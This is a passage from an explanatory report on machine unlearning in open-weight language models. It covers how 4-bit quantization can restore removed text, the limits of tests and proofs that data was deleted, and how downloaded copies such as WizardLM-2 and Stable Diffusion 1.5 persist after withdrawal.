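Most of these results come from the simplest kind of quantization, which rounds each weight to the nearest level. Zhang and colleagues also tried GPTQ and AWQ, two more elaborate methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors. On the news collection, gradient ascent with KLR had a verbatim score of 14.1 in full precision. At 4 bits, it scored 33.8 with simple rounding, 33.2 with GPTQ and 33.7 with AWQ. The original model scored 34.2 at 4 bits with simple rounding. The sample text is usually general, such as Wikipedia articles, so reducing errors on it doesn't specifically protect the changes that unlearning made.

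Gradient ascent without a retaining loss broke the model. The model's verbatim and knowledge scores on the removed data were zero at every precision, but its score on the knowledge it was meant to keep was also zero, so these results don't show that the method resists rounding.

### Why small changes should usually survive

Rounding erases the change from 40 to 43, but it can also enlarge a change. If unlearning moves a weight from 36 to 39, 36 rounds to 25 and 39 rounds to 50, so a change of 3 becomes a change of 25. A change much smaller than the step survives if it takes the weight past the midpoint between two levels, although Zhang and colleagues write that a change must exceed the step to survive.

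If the weights are spread evenly between the levels, a change of 3 crosses a midpoint in 3 cases out of 25, and each crossing moves the rounded weight by 25. The average change after rounding is therefore (3/25) × 25 = 3, the same as before. Rounding makes individual weights wrong, but the errors largely cancel over millions of weights. Audio engineers use a similar effect when they add faint noise to a recording before reducing its precision.

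Yuan and Yuan (2026) argue in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* that if unlearning made small changes to weights throughout the model, 4-bit rounding should have kept most of their combined effect. They therefore checked which weights the unlearning software had changed, and found that most had not changed at all.

### How the software froze the weights

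The cause is bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that covers a very wide range of sizes but has only 128 values between one power of two and the next. The gaps between values therefore grow with the size of the number. Neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart near 0.01 but only about 0.000008 apart near 0.001.

At a learning rate of 0.00001, a typical early training step would change a weight by roughly that amount. If the weight is 0.01, the nearest storable value to the result is still 0.01, so the software rounds it back. The next step starts from the same value, so even a thousand such steps in one direction would leave the weight unchanged. A weight of 0.001 can move because the storable values around it are close enough together. At this learning rate, only weights smaller than about 0.004 can move.

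The code that Zhang and colleagues published stores weights this way. Yuan and Yuan ran it and found that 83% of the weights ended with exactly the same values they started with. Almost 99% of those that changed had values within 0.004 of zero. With another widely used package, running on a single graphics processor, 88% to 95% of the weights stayed the same. The models had still learned to stop reciting the text, but nearly all of the change was in their smallest weights.

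Some 4-bit formats round small weights especially coarsely. In FP4, any weight smaller than about 8.6% of the largest in its group becomes either zero or a tiny fixed value. The weights that changed are concentrated in this range instead of being spread across many levels, so their rounding errors no longer cancel.

To test this explanation, Yuan and Yuan repeated the news experiment on Llama 2 7B with NPO and GDR, using three random seeds. They changed only how the software rounded each weight when storing it. It chose the bfloat16 value above or below at random, with the nearer one more likely, instead of always choosing the nearest. A step of 0.00001 across a gap of 0.00006 then moves the weight about one time in six, so repeated steps add up to roughly the right total. The share of weights that moved rose from 17% to 92%, and the verbatim score after FP4 rounding fell from 30.2 to 0.09.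 Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights during training worked almost as well, with a score of 0.45. Storing the optimiser's running averages at 32 bits, while still rounding the weights to the nearest bfloat16 value, made no real difference.

Another experiment avoided bfloat16 by training a one-billion-weight model on TOFU entirely at 32 bits, and allowed only about 9% of its weights to change. FP4 rounding raised the probability of the forgotten answers by 26 percentage points when these were the smallest weights, but did not raise it when they were the same number of random or large weights. Concentrating the changes in weights near zero is therefore enough to make unlearning fragile, whatever causes that concentration.

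The same weakness shows up in pruning, which shrinks a model by setting its smallest weights to zero. In a related run, when unlearning had changed only small weights, pruning the smallest 20% of the weights raised the probability of the forgotten answers by 39 points.

Five of the seven public unlearning repositories that Yuan and Yuan examined store weights in this fragile way by default when they run on a single graphics processor. One of the five switches to a 32-bit copy when it runs on several processors. Two teams could therefore use that repository with the same settings, and only the team using a single processor would find that rounding reverses unlearning.

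### Where the correction falls short

The fall from 30.2 to 0.09 overstates how well the repaired method removed the news articles. A model retrained without them scores about 20, because it can still predict some of the wording. A score near zero means the unlearning went too far, and the membership test confirmed this. The unlearning had also gone too far in the frozen model before rounding.

Yuan and Yuan therefore stopped training earlier, when the membership score was closest to that of the retrained reference. The verbatim scores at that point were:

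| How the software stored weights | Before rounding | After FP4 rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest bfloat16 value | 9.1 | 34.0 |
| Random choice between neighbouring values | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| 32-bit copy | 12.7 | 14.8 |

This fairer comparison still supports the explanation. In a second set of runs, all 15 frozen models checked gained between 20 and 27 points after rounding, while the 15 with random rounding gained between 0.4 and 4.2 points. The repair removed about 92% of the rebound, leaving roughly two points of it.

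Cruder quantization brought back more of the removed text. When Yuan and Yuan rounded the weights in very large groups without using any sample text, random rounding during training cut the recovery by only 30% to 50%. All the weights in a group share one step size, set by the largest weight, so the rounding levels are far apart for the others. Rounding this coarse can restore text even when the unlearning has changed weights throughout the model.

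Group size mattered for GPTQ too. In one run with a frozen model, the verbatim score rose only from 9.1 to 11.2 with groups of 128 weights, but to 19.2 when each row of a weight table formed a single group. Zhang and colleagues did not state their group sizes, so their GPTQ results are hard to compare with later ones. Readers also can't judge a provider's claim that a removal survives "4-bit quantization" without knowing the group size.

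Frozen weights also explain only part of the rebound. On the one-billion-weight model, raising the learning rate by 40% cut the rebound from 26.3 to 7.4 points, although more than 99% of the changes were still among the smallest weights. Larger changes evidently survive rounding better even among those weights. On Llama 2 7B, training only the small weights at 32 bits reproduced the rebound under GPTQ but only part of it under FP4.

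Verbatim scores also don't measure how much information a model retains. On questions about the forgotten articles, the frozen news model scored about 49 before FP4 rounding and 48 after it, while the retrained reference in Zhang and colleagues' experiment scored 33. The frozen model had therefore kept much of the information even before rounding brought back the wording.

Better storage can also make the model lose more of the knowledge it should keep. After ten passes through the data, the model with random rounding scored 33.6 for retained knowledge at 4 bits, against 45.6 for the frozen model. The frozen model scored higher partly because it returned towards the original. But freezing also limits the damage unlearning can do, so a provider who fixes the storage without lowering the learning rate or stopping sooner may ruin the model. With a gradient-ascent method on Qwen2.5 1.5B, the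 repaired software completely removed the answers to be forgotten, but it also cut the probability of the retained answers to 26%, then to 6% after FP4 rounding.

The pattern held on several other models. With NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, FP4 rounding raised the probability of the forgotten answers from 14% to 36% when the weights were frozen, and from 2.9% to 3.6% when they were not. On Qwen3.8 27B, where the researchers trained only four layers, freezing mostly prevented the unlearning from working, and the forgotten answers kept a probability of 58%, compared with 8% under random rounding. In a test on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, rounding restored nothing. Most of these experiments used two or three random seeds, and none covered models with 70 billion weights or more.

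### Passing the test proves little

A rounding test can find a failed removal, but a model can pass it while still retaining the data. Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to carry out 100 successive removal requests on Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero and stayed there after 4-bit rounding. Paraphrased questions, a jailbreak prompt and five worked examples from the forget set recovered at most 0.03%. A short relearning run then brought accuracy back to 78.2%.

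The activations help explain this. Their distance from their original positions was 31.7 after unlearning, 32.2 after rounding and only 1.0 after relearning. Rounding moves each weight to a nearby level, which was far too little to reverse such a large shift. This model had also lost its accuracy on retained data, so the removal was not clean.

Damage to a model does not always stop rounding from bringing back removed text, though. Whether rounding can repair a broken model depends on how the unlearning broke it. In Zhang and colleagues' news experiment, NPO without a retaining loss had reduced the model's retained-knowledge score to zero. Rounding the model to 4 bits raised that score to 27.9 and the verbatim score from zero to 16.2.

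Anyone who has both versions of a model can first run a simpler check by counting how many weights are exactly the same in both. Yuan and Yuan suggest that providers do this during unlearning and look more closely if no more than 40% of the weights have changed. In their tests, that cutoff correctly predicted whether FP4 rounding would bring back a substantial amount of forgotten material for 62 of 67 TOFU models and all 23 models in a separate set. The count should include only the layers that the unlearning method was meant to change, since some methods deliberately leave the rest alone. A low share of changed weights is a good reason to try 4-bit rounding straight away, though a high share doesn't show that the data is gone.

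### Methods designed to survive rounding

Zhang and colleagues proposed making larger changes to fewer parts of the model. Their method, SURE, measures which parts respond most strongly to the forgetting loss and trains only those, at a higher learning rate. With gradient ascent and KLR on the Harry Potter books, the verbatim score was 16.6 in full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. Without SURE, it rose from 23.8 to 75.6. (The paper's main results give 13.0 instead of 23.8 for this model before rounding, with the same score afterwards.)

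The larger changes could seriously harm the model's other abilities. When the researchers added SURE to gradient ascent with GDR, the model's score fell from 35.1 to 0.2 on a test of truthful answers and from 6.7 to zero on general trivia. They also found the method very sensitive to its settings.

Yuan and Yuan's results suggest that SURE keeps rounding from bringing back the forgotten answers in large part because it uses a higher learning rate. When they ran SURE at a rate of 0.00001, 92% of the weights in the selected parts stayed frozen, and FP4 rounding raised the probability of the forgotten answers by six points. At three times that rate, more of the weights moved and that increase disappeared.

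Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is another way to make larger changes without retraining every weight separately. It leaves a table of weights W₀ fixed and trains two much thinner tables, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

The rank, r, sets how thin the two tables are, and α scales the change. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) argue that this restriction protects the model's general abilities, so the provider can use learning rates at least ten times higher than usual. They add the finished change to the original weights before rounding, so users download an ordinary model with no separate part to leave out.

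With NPO and GDR on the Harry Potter books, LoRA made the unlearned model's usefulness less sensitive to rounding. Rounding to 4 bits lowered the LoRA model's retained-knowledge score from 59.7 to 58.1, while the score of a model unlearned by ordinary training fell from 60.1 to 50.2. The LoRA model's verbatim score was 22.7 in full precision and 20.3 at 4 bits.

It is much less clear that LoRA stops removed text from coming back, because hardly any came back without it in this experiment. After 4-bit rounding, none of the ordinary unlearned models gained more than 1.4 points on either the verbatim or the knowledge score for the forget set, and most scored lower. Abitante and colleagues present their results as confirming the failure that Zhang and colleagues found, but their comparison models did not show it. Some of the LoRA models had also forgotten very little before rounding. On the news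 collection, the one trained with gradient ascent and KLR had a verbatim score of 52.3, close to the original model's 56.9. A proper test would apply LoRA in a setting where ordinary unlearning fails at 4 bits and count how many weights had moved in each model.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, choose more carefully where to intervene. They disturb the model's input, then restore the internal values of one component at a time to see which restorations bring back the right answer. This identifies a few layers that seem important for recalling facts. KUDA then trains part of those layers, typically four of them, to push the activations for the forgotten material away from their original positions. It also removes the parts of each update that would most affect the activations for retained material.

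Fang and colleagues' method greatly reduced recitation and did less damage than most of the other methods they tried. They rounded their unlearned models to 8 and 4 bits and report no evident recovery at either precision. This fits the idea that strong changes in a few places survive rounding better than faint ones, though the outcome for Yi-6B shows why a relearning test is still necessary.

### Why a full-precision release needs more testing

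A provider who publishes 16-bit weights in effect also publishes the lower-precision versions that people can make from them. Common software can round a model to 4 bits as it loads, with a single setting and no access to the forget set. A person who only wants to run the model on a home computer can therefore restore removed text by accident.

A provider that tests only the 16-bit file may not have tested the version many people use. Zhang and colleagues' model recited less of the novels than the retrained reference did at 16 and 8 bits, so testing it only at 16 bits would have been misleading. Testing one 4-bit version is not enough either, since FP4 and GPTQ, or two group sizes in the same program, can give different results. The provider cannot require users to choose a format in which the removal held.

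Outsiders who have the full-precision weights can find the problem. They can round the old and new versions in the same way, compare them, and repeat the test in other formats. If the new model recites the removed text only at 4 bits, the information was still in the 16-bit weights. Anyone who has a reference model retrained without the data should round that too, because 4-bit rounding changes any model's scores.

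### Models published only at 4 bits

Some providers now do most of the rounding themselves. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 with most of their weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did much the same with Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, using 4-bit integers. Both companies included the rounding in the later stages of training so that the models would work well at that precision. All three are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks called experts. The experts hold most of the weights and are stored at 4 bits, while the other parts have higher precision.

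Anyone can convert these files to 16 bits, and people do so to train the models further. The conversion only stores the same rounded values in a larger format. It cannot recover the finer differences between weights that existed in the provider's training software before the final rounding.

Suppose OpenAI removed a set of documents from gpt-oss-120b, checked the result at 16 bits and published a new 4-bit file. Outsiders could compare it with the original 4-bit file, and if every number matched, they would know the published model had not changed. If a few numbers differed, they could not tell whether the unlearning had changed the weights only slightly or rounding had erased most of the change. Without OpenAI's private 16-bit weights, they also could not check a score measured on them or round them to 8 bits to find the precision at which the text came back.

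A provider could still test the published file for recitation and relearning, and those tests are more informative for a 4-bit release because most people who run the model will use the same rounded weights that were tested. A 16-bit release offers no such assurance, since users may round the weights themselves. The 4-bit release's advantage shrinks once people convert the model, train it and round it again, perhaps in a different format.

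How well unlearning works on mixture-of-experts models that use MXFP4 is not yet known. Yuan and Yuan tried MXFP4 on some of their smaller models, but none of their experiments used a mixture-of-experts model.

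## Can a test prove that the data is gone?

If a model recites a removed passage, or relearns removed facts much faster than a fair control does, its weights still hold some of that information. If it does neither, the weights may still hold information that the tests missed. Yi-6B, for example, passed several tests before a short relearning run restored nearly all its accuracy on the forget set. Testers can add more prompts, number formats and retraining settings, but they cannot cover everything that people might try on a downloaded copy.

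Different tests can also give conflicting results. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, distinguishes evidence in a model's responses from evidence in its weights. It notes that a model can meet one criterion and fail another, so a provider can make an incomplete removal look complete by choosing which results to publish.

### When recovered information does not prove failure

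A model may reproduce a fact from removed data because the fact also appears in data that the provider lawfully kept. If a removed interview and a public company register both name the same director, a model retrained without the interview would name that director too. A correct answer proves that removal failed only if the model could not have derived it from the retained data.

Word-for-word recitation is stronger evidence, but it has a similar weakness, because a model can complete text that was deleted from its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and tested them on the opening 50 tokens of every training document. When a model was given the first 25 tokens and produced the next 25 exactly, the researchers deleted that sequence from the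 training data. They trained new models from scratch on what was left, and these still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. Some of these had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. A stricter filter that also deleted partial matches reduced the share to about 1%.

Liu and colleagues also built training sets that shared no long run of tokens with a chosen text, yet models trained on them could complete that text word for word. A provider could therefore search its data for a passage, truthfully report no match, and still publish a model that reproduces it. Reproducing the text proves that the weights hold it, but not that the provider failed to delete a particular record. This difference matters little to a person whose address the model outputs, but it matters to anyone checking whether the provider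 retrained the model.

### Testing without a retrained reference

A reference model retrained without the data would settle many of these doubts, but outsiders rarely have one. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain why this undermines the usual membership tests. Such a test is convincing only if it rarely flags a model that was not trained on the record in question. Measuring that false positive rate would mean training many models without the record and counting how often the test flags them. Outsiders cannot do this because they do not know the rest of the training data and could not afford the training.

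The usual substitutes for this measurement are unreliable. Text written after the model's training ended differs in topic and vocabulary from older text, so a test that compares the two may only be detecting their dates. A publisher could instead compare a published article with its unpublished drafts. But other websites may have quoted the published version, and a model trained on those sites could assign it a higher probability than the drafts even if the article itself was not in the training data.

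One of the sound alternatives that Zhang, Das and colleagues propose is for the data's owner to plant a random marker before publishing. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article. It can later rank all one billion possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model never saw the article, the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so:

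false positive rate ≤ k / N

N is the number of possible markers, and the test flags the model if the real marker ranks among the top k. The real marker would rank first by coincidence only one time in a billion.

The same ranking could test a corrected model. If the real number still came first, the removal would almost certainly have failed, unless the provider had kept another copy of the article. If it ranked in the middle, the model would look like one never trained on the number, though suppression could produce the same result. The method works only if the owner planted the marker before the model was trained.

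### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no one can read a model's entire history from its weights, because training with or without a given record can produce the same weights. If someone could, they would need none of these tests.

Their argument starts from a single training step, which averages over a batch of b examples:

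θ_new = θ_old − η · (1/b) · [∇L(x₁) + … + ∇L(x_b)]

Here θ stands for the weights, η is the learning rate, and each ∇L is the direction in which one example pushes the weights. Two different batches can have almost the same average gradient. If a provider finds a substitute for every batch that contained a disputed record, it can write a training log in which the record never appears. The forged log contains the real weights but a false list of data. An auditor who repeats each step will accept the log if the results match within a small tolerance.

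Larger batches make forgery easier. If σ² is the variance of the steps from single examples, the chance that the step from a batch of b examples differs from the average step by d or more is at most σ²/(b·d²). With large enough batches, almost all steps are close to the average and so close to one another.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a particular image, they drew random batches without it and kept the one whose result was closest to that of the original step. With 1,000 images in each batch, the forged weights differed from the real ones by a total distance of about 0.000001.

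Approximate unlearning aims for weights close to those that retraining without the data could have produced. If a forged log exists, the original weights already meet that standard, and the provider could claim success without changing anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a property of the procedure, so an auditor has to check what the provider did.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reply that an auditor would catch the known forgeries. Even an honest training step gives slightly different weights when repeated, because graphics processors add numbers in varying orders. The researchers measured these differences and found that forgeries usually produced much larger ones. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the difference was at least 10,000 times the largest honest one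 at 32-bit precision, and about 100 times with bfloat16.

Replacing a single example is easier to hide. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, some of these forgeries had errors about as large as those from honest training, though others in the same training run were easy to spot. The forgeries worked worst when the model was learning a lot from the replaced example because it still predicted that example poorly.

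The auditor also has to decide how much error to accept. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, by Baluta and colleagues, describes a test for whether two different samples could have produced the same training step. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta's group would accept no error, because identical hardware, software and random seeds should reproduce a step exactly. Suliman's group found that this holds on the same graphics processor with the right settings, but that a different processor gave errors of up to 0.000001. An auditor without the original hardware could therefore reject an honest log. The largest model Suliman's group tested had fewer than six million weights, so the results are weak evidence of how hard it would be to forge a log for a large language model.

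For open-weight models, the argument means that people cannot prove from the downloaded files which data the provider used to make the new weights. Comparing the old and new files shows them only that the weights changed, and they usually have no training log to check.

Testing the weights can still be useful, because the forging argument concerns where the weights came from, while extraction and relearning tests look for what they still contain. Even if Meta produced a flawless log showing that Llama 3.1 70B was never trained on the Harry Potter novels, the model would still reproduce the first one.

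### Certified unlearning

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, called certified unlearning. It requires the models that unlearning produces to be statistically hard to tell apart from models made without the forget set. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use a definition equivalent to this:

Pr[U(D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ

U(D, F) is the model produced by training on the data D and then unlearning the forget set F. R(D∖F) is the model that a reference procedure, such as retraining, produces from the retain set alone. S is any collection of possible models. The inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped, so no outcome can be much more likely under one procedure than under the other. The number ε limits the ratio between the probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference. If δ is zero, an ε of 0.1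 allows a ratio of about 1.1, while an ε of 10 allows about 22,000, which makes the guarantee very weak.

The definition covers every model the procedure might produce, depending on its random choices, so a single published file cannot show that the guarantee holds.

Most of the proofs also assume that the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, which is not true of large neural networks. Certified methods typically add random noise to hide what remains of the forget set, and this can ruin the model's accuracy. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) describes a way to use less noise, based on how close the models trained with and without the forget set are. Its guarantee holds only if the two models are as close as assumed, and in practice the researchers estimate the distance.

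Sarmasarkar and colleagues developed an audit that can show a claimed ε is too small. In the simplest version, a coin toss decides which of two batches of data goes into the training data. The provider's procedure then trains a model and unlearns that batch. The auditor examines the finished model and guesses which batch was used. After perfect unlearning, the auditor would be right half the time.

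If the procedure meets the definition with δ = 0, both possible models are within ε of the same reference, and so within 2ε of each other. This limits the share of correct guesses, p, to e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε)). Solving for ε gives a lower bound:

ε ≥ ½ · ln(p / (1 − p))

If the auditor is right 90% of the time, ε must be at least 1.1, and at 99% it must be at least 2.3. The full audit corrects for lucky guesses and uses more batches, which allows much higher bounds.

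On an image classifier, the lower bound was 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by training on the retain set, and 142.5 for a method whose certificate assumes a convex loss. The classifier's loss was not convex, so the certificate offered no protection. On a small text model trained on Shakespeare, the bound for gradient ascent was only 0.17.

The audit gives only a lower bound on ε, so a low result does not show that the true ε is low. For one certified method, the audit gave a bound of about zero even at settings where the certificate guaranteed only that ε was at most 100,000. The auditor found no difference, but one may still exist, and every other test of removal has the same limit.

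Outsiders cannot run this audit on a published model, because they would need the training data and the code for both training and unlearning. They would also have to repeat the process many times. For the methods without certificates, the researchers used 50 runs to prepare the guesses and another 10 to test them. That many runs is feasible for a small classifier but not for a model with 70 billion weights.

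### Proving what the provider did

As Thudi and colleagues point out, a certificate is worth little unless the provider can show that it ran the certified procedure. The most direct evidence is a complete record of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a training transcript that contains the settings, the data in the order it was used and snapshots of the weights during training. Repeating the entire run would take as much computation as the original training, so an auditor could realistically repeat only parts of it.

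Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose ways to make training records harder to fake. The provider commits to a random seed in advance, which makes it harder to choose convenient batches afterwards. Models also fit data unusually well just after training on it, so an auditor can look for signs of a particular example in the snapshots. In experiments, these checks caught all the attacks known from earlier work on proofs of training.

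A provider that doesn't want to show anyone its data could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning and adds defences against two published ways of forging batches.

Another way to prove deletion uses trusted hardware. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that runs the computation in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement about the code it ran. The provider first proves that the original model learned from the record. After a deletion request, it proves that it retrained the affected parts without the record and that later answers come from the new model. The system splits the data among several smaller models, so only some need retraining. The widely used version of the enclave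 gave programs about 94 megabytes of protected memory, so the system had to keep most of its data outside and check that nobody had altered it. At full precision, Llama 3.1 70B is about 1,500 times the size of that protected memory.

For any of these proofs, a provider has to prepare before training begins. It needs to publish a digital fingerprint of the dataset, fix the random seeds, and save the order of the data and regular snapshots of the weights. Later it must show these to an auditor or produce a cryptographic proof about them. A provider that kept no such records cannot reconstruct trustworthy ones after a complaint.

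Weng and colleagues worry that a company could remove data from one copy of a model but use another to answer users. This is easier to check when the weights are open. If the proof of removal includes a fingerprint of the new weights, anyone who downloads them can confirm that they have the version the proof covers.

A valid proof can show that a record was absent from every batch, but near-duplicates of the kind that Liu and colleagues found may have stayed in the data. Thudi and colleagues add that a provider could honestly run the computation on examples chosen to imitate the deleted ones, so auditors also need to know where the data came from. *Forget Unlearning* shows that when people delete their data in response to a published model, the remaining records can depend on the deleted ones. In that case, even retraining from scratch may not protect a deleted record.

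### Evidence from comparing the old and new models

Two proposals from 2026 compare a model before and after unlearning, which requires far less than a full training record. A model can pass checks of its outputs even if its internals haven't changed, so *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) compares the internal values that the old and new models produce for the same inputs.

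The method uses four measures for each example: which units respond most strongly, how far the internal values moved, whether the example still has the same nearest neighbours, and how close it remains to others of its kind. A removal passes if at least two measures show a clearly larger change for the forgotten examples than for similar retained ones. This comparison matters because any update can shift a model's internal values. In one set of tests, omitting the comparison cut accuracy from 99.1% to 84.2% when the request covered a whole category, and from 95.7% to 77.4% when it covered individual examples.

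Across all the main tests, the method was 98.9% accurate for categories and 94.9% accurate for individual examples. These figures measure how well it detected that someone had carried out an unlearning procedure, not whether the data was gone. When the researchers retrained a model and left out only three quarters of the examples they were supposed to remove, the method still accepted the result 84% of the time for categories and 65% of the time for individual examples.

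Zhou and colleagues tested only image classifiers. In language models, RMU changes internal values greatly, yet relearning can restore much of the information. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also compares internal values, but tries to measure how much information was removed. It reports that existing methods can appear effective while the model still holds the data internally.

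Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that providers should treat evidence of deletion as a goal in its own right, which they call auditability. Their score for an answer is the average, over its tokens, of:

log p_old(token) − log p_new(token)

A high score means the new model assigns the answer a much lower probability than the old one did. A removal is auditable if this score clearly separates the forget set from the retain set.

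None of the eleven unlearning methods tested on the TOFU benchmark met all four criteria: auditability, forgetting, keeping the model's other knowledge, and not revealing which data was removed. Eight were auditable, but only one, DPO, kept enough of the model's other knowledge, and it revealed which data was removed. NPO and two others met every criterion except keeping other knowledge.

In this study the provider calculates the score, but anyone with both sets of weights and the disputed records could calculate it too. The score shows that the new model responds differently to those records, but suppressing the information without removing it can have the same effect. For methods with weak scores, Tiwary and colleagues add a training stage that raises the score directly, aiming for a gap of 6, at which each token is typically about 400 times less probable than before. A provider that trains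 for the score can therefore produce a high one even if the information is still in the weights.

The full system improved results on the other criteria by having the original model draft each answer and rejecting drafts with high scores. A provider could run this system on its own computers, but offering it as a download would require publishing the original weights, which still hold the data.

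## What happens to the copies that have already been downloaded?

Even a perfect, proven removal changes only the new files. People who downloaded the old ones still have them and may have passed them on. Much of this sharing happens on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model on its own page, called a repository. The site had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which covers 2.2 billion downloads from the site, describes a new layer of developers who quantize and adapt other people's models.

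Copies of a single model can therefore end up in many places, and the provider controls only its own repository.

| Where the copy is | Who can remove it | Would the provider know about it? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's repository | The provider or the hosting site | Yes |
| A mirror, meaning an unchanged copy that someone else uploaded | The uploader or the hosting site | Only if it searches, and the mirror may have a different name |
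| A quantized version | The uploader or the hosting site | Probably, if the name or description mentions the original |
| A version that someone trained further or merged with another model | Its maker or the hosting site | Only if the maker names the parent model |
| A commercial host that runs the model for customers | The host | Only if the host advertises the model under its real name |
| A private disk or a company's own server | The owner | No |

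### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024, WizardLM, a team of Microsoft researchers, announced three chat models called WizardLM-2. The team made the largest, which has 141 billion weights, by training Mistral AI's open-weight model Mixtral 8x22B a little further. *Introducing WizardLM-2!* offered the largest and smallest models for immediate download under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files.

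The weights were taken down within hours. WizardLM apologised on Hugging Face, saying it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for abusive output required for all its new models. It promised to complete the test quickly and release the model again. By then several people had downloaded the files and uploaded them to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment.

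OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had already added WizardLM-2 to its service under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". It kept the model available after the withdrawal and had another company, Vijil, test it for toxicity. OctoAI's *toxicity test results for wizardlm 2 8x22b* reports a score of 98.33, compared with 89.46 for the Mixtral model it came from, with higher scores meaning less toxic output. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, but the score suggests that people who kept copies had little reason to think them dangerous. The case therefore may not show how people would treat a model known to contain illegal material. The withdrawal also attracted attention, and OctoAI described Reddit users clamouring for a model they presumed was toxic.

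Copies of WizardLM-2 are still easy to find. In July 2026, the Hugging Face user alpindale was still offering the largest model as *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, with 9,808 downloads over the previous month. Another user, amazingvince, re-uploaded the smallest model as *Not-WizardLM-2-7B*. Protect AI, a company that checks model files for security problems, lists at least nine quantized files of the smallest model from a third user. The commercial host Novita AI still had its *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page online in October 2025, a year and a half after Microsoft's researchers pulled the model.

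### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and LAION-5B

WizardLM-2 was public for only a few hours, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, was on Hugging Face for about two years. The company Runway created it, and Stability AI paid for the computing power. Its training images came from LAION-5B, the nonprofit LAION's huge index of links to online images with their captions.

In December 2023, a Stanford University report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), showed that the index included child sexual abuse material. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, and used similarity searches and classifiers to find more candidates. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports that the search found more than 3,000 suspected images and that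 outside organisations confirmed about a third of them.

LAION took the index offline at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version without 2,236 of the links, including 1,008 that the Stanford report had found. Many of these links were probably already dead, so fewer than 2,236 still led to abuse images.

LAION could not clean copies of the index that people had already downloaded. In his report, Thiel warned that anyone who had downloaded the indexed images, even as late as 2023, possessed thousands of illegal ones.

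In the report, Thiel was cautious about how much these images had affected the models, but judged that they probably had some influence. Repeated copies were a particular concern because they could reinforce the likeness of specific victims. An image generator can also combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sexual activity, even if no training image shows both, so a model retrained on the cleaned index might still produce abuse material.

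When LAION published the cleaned index, Thiel praised the work but called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce child abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway had deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face the day before. It described the deletion as a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", without mentioning the abuse images.

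IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) gives a different account. Its writers had been asking Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, why they still offered the model, and believed their questions had led to its removal. Hugging Face told them it had not taken the model down, and Runway did not reply. The timing fits their account, but Runway's statement does not confirm it.

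People had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than six million times in the month before the article, more than any other image generator on the site. It was still on Civitai, along with hundreds of models made from it. Civitai said it did not know what data the model was trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse.

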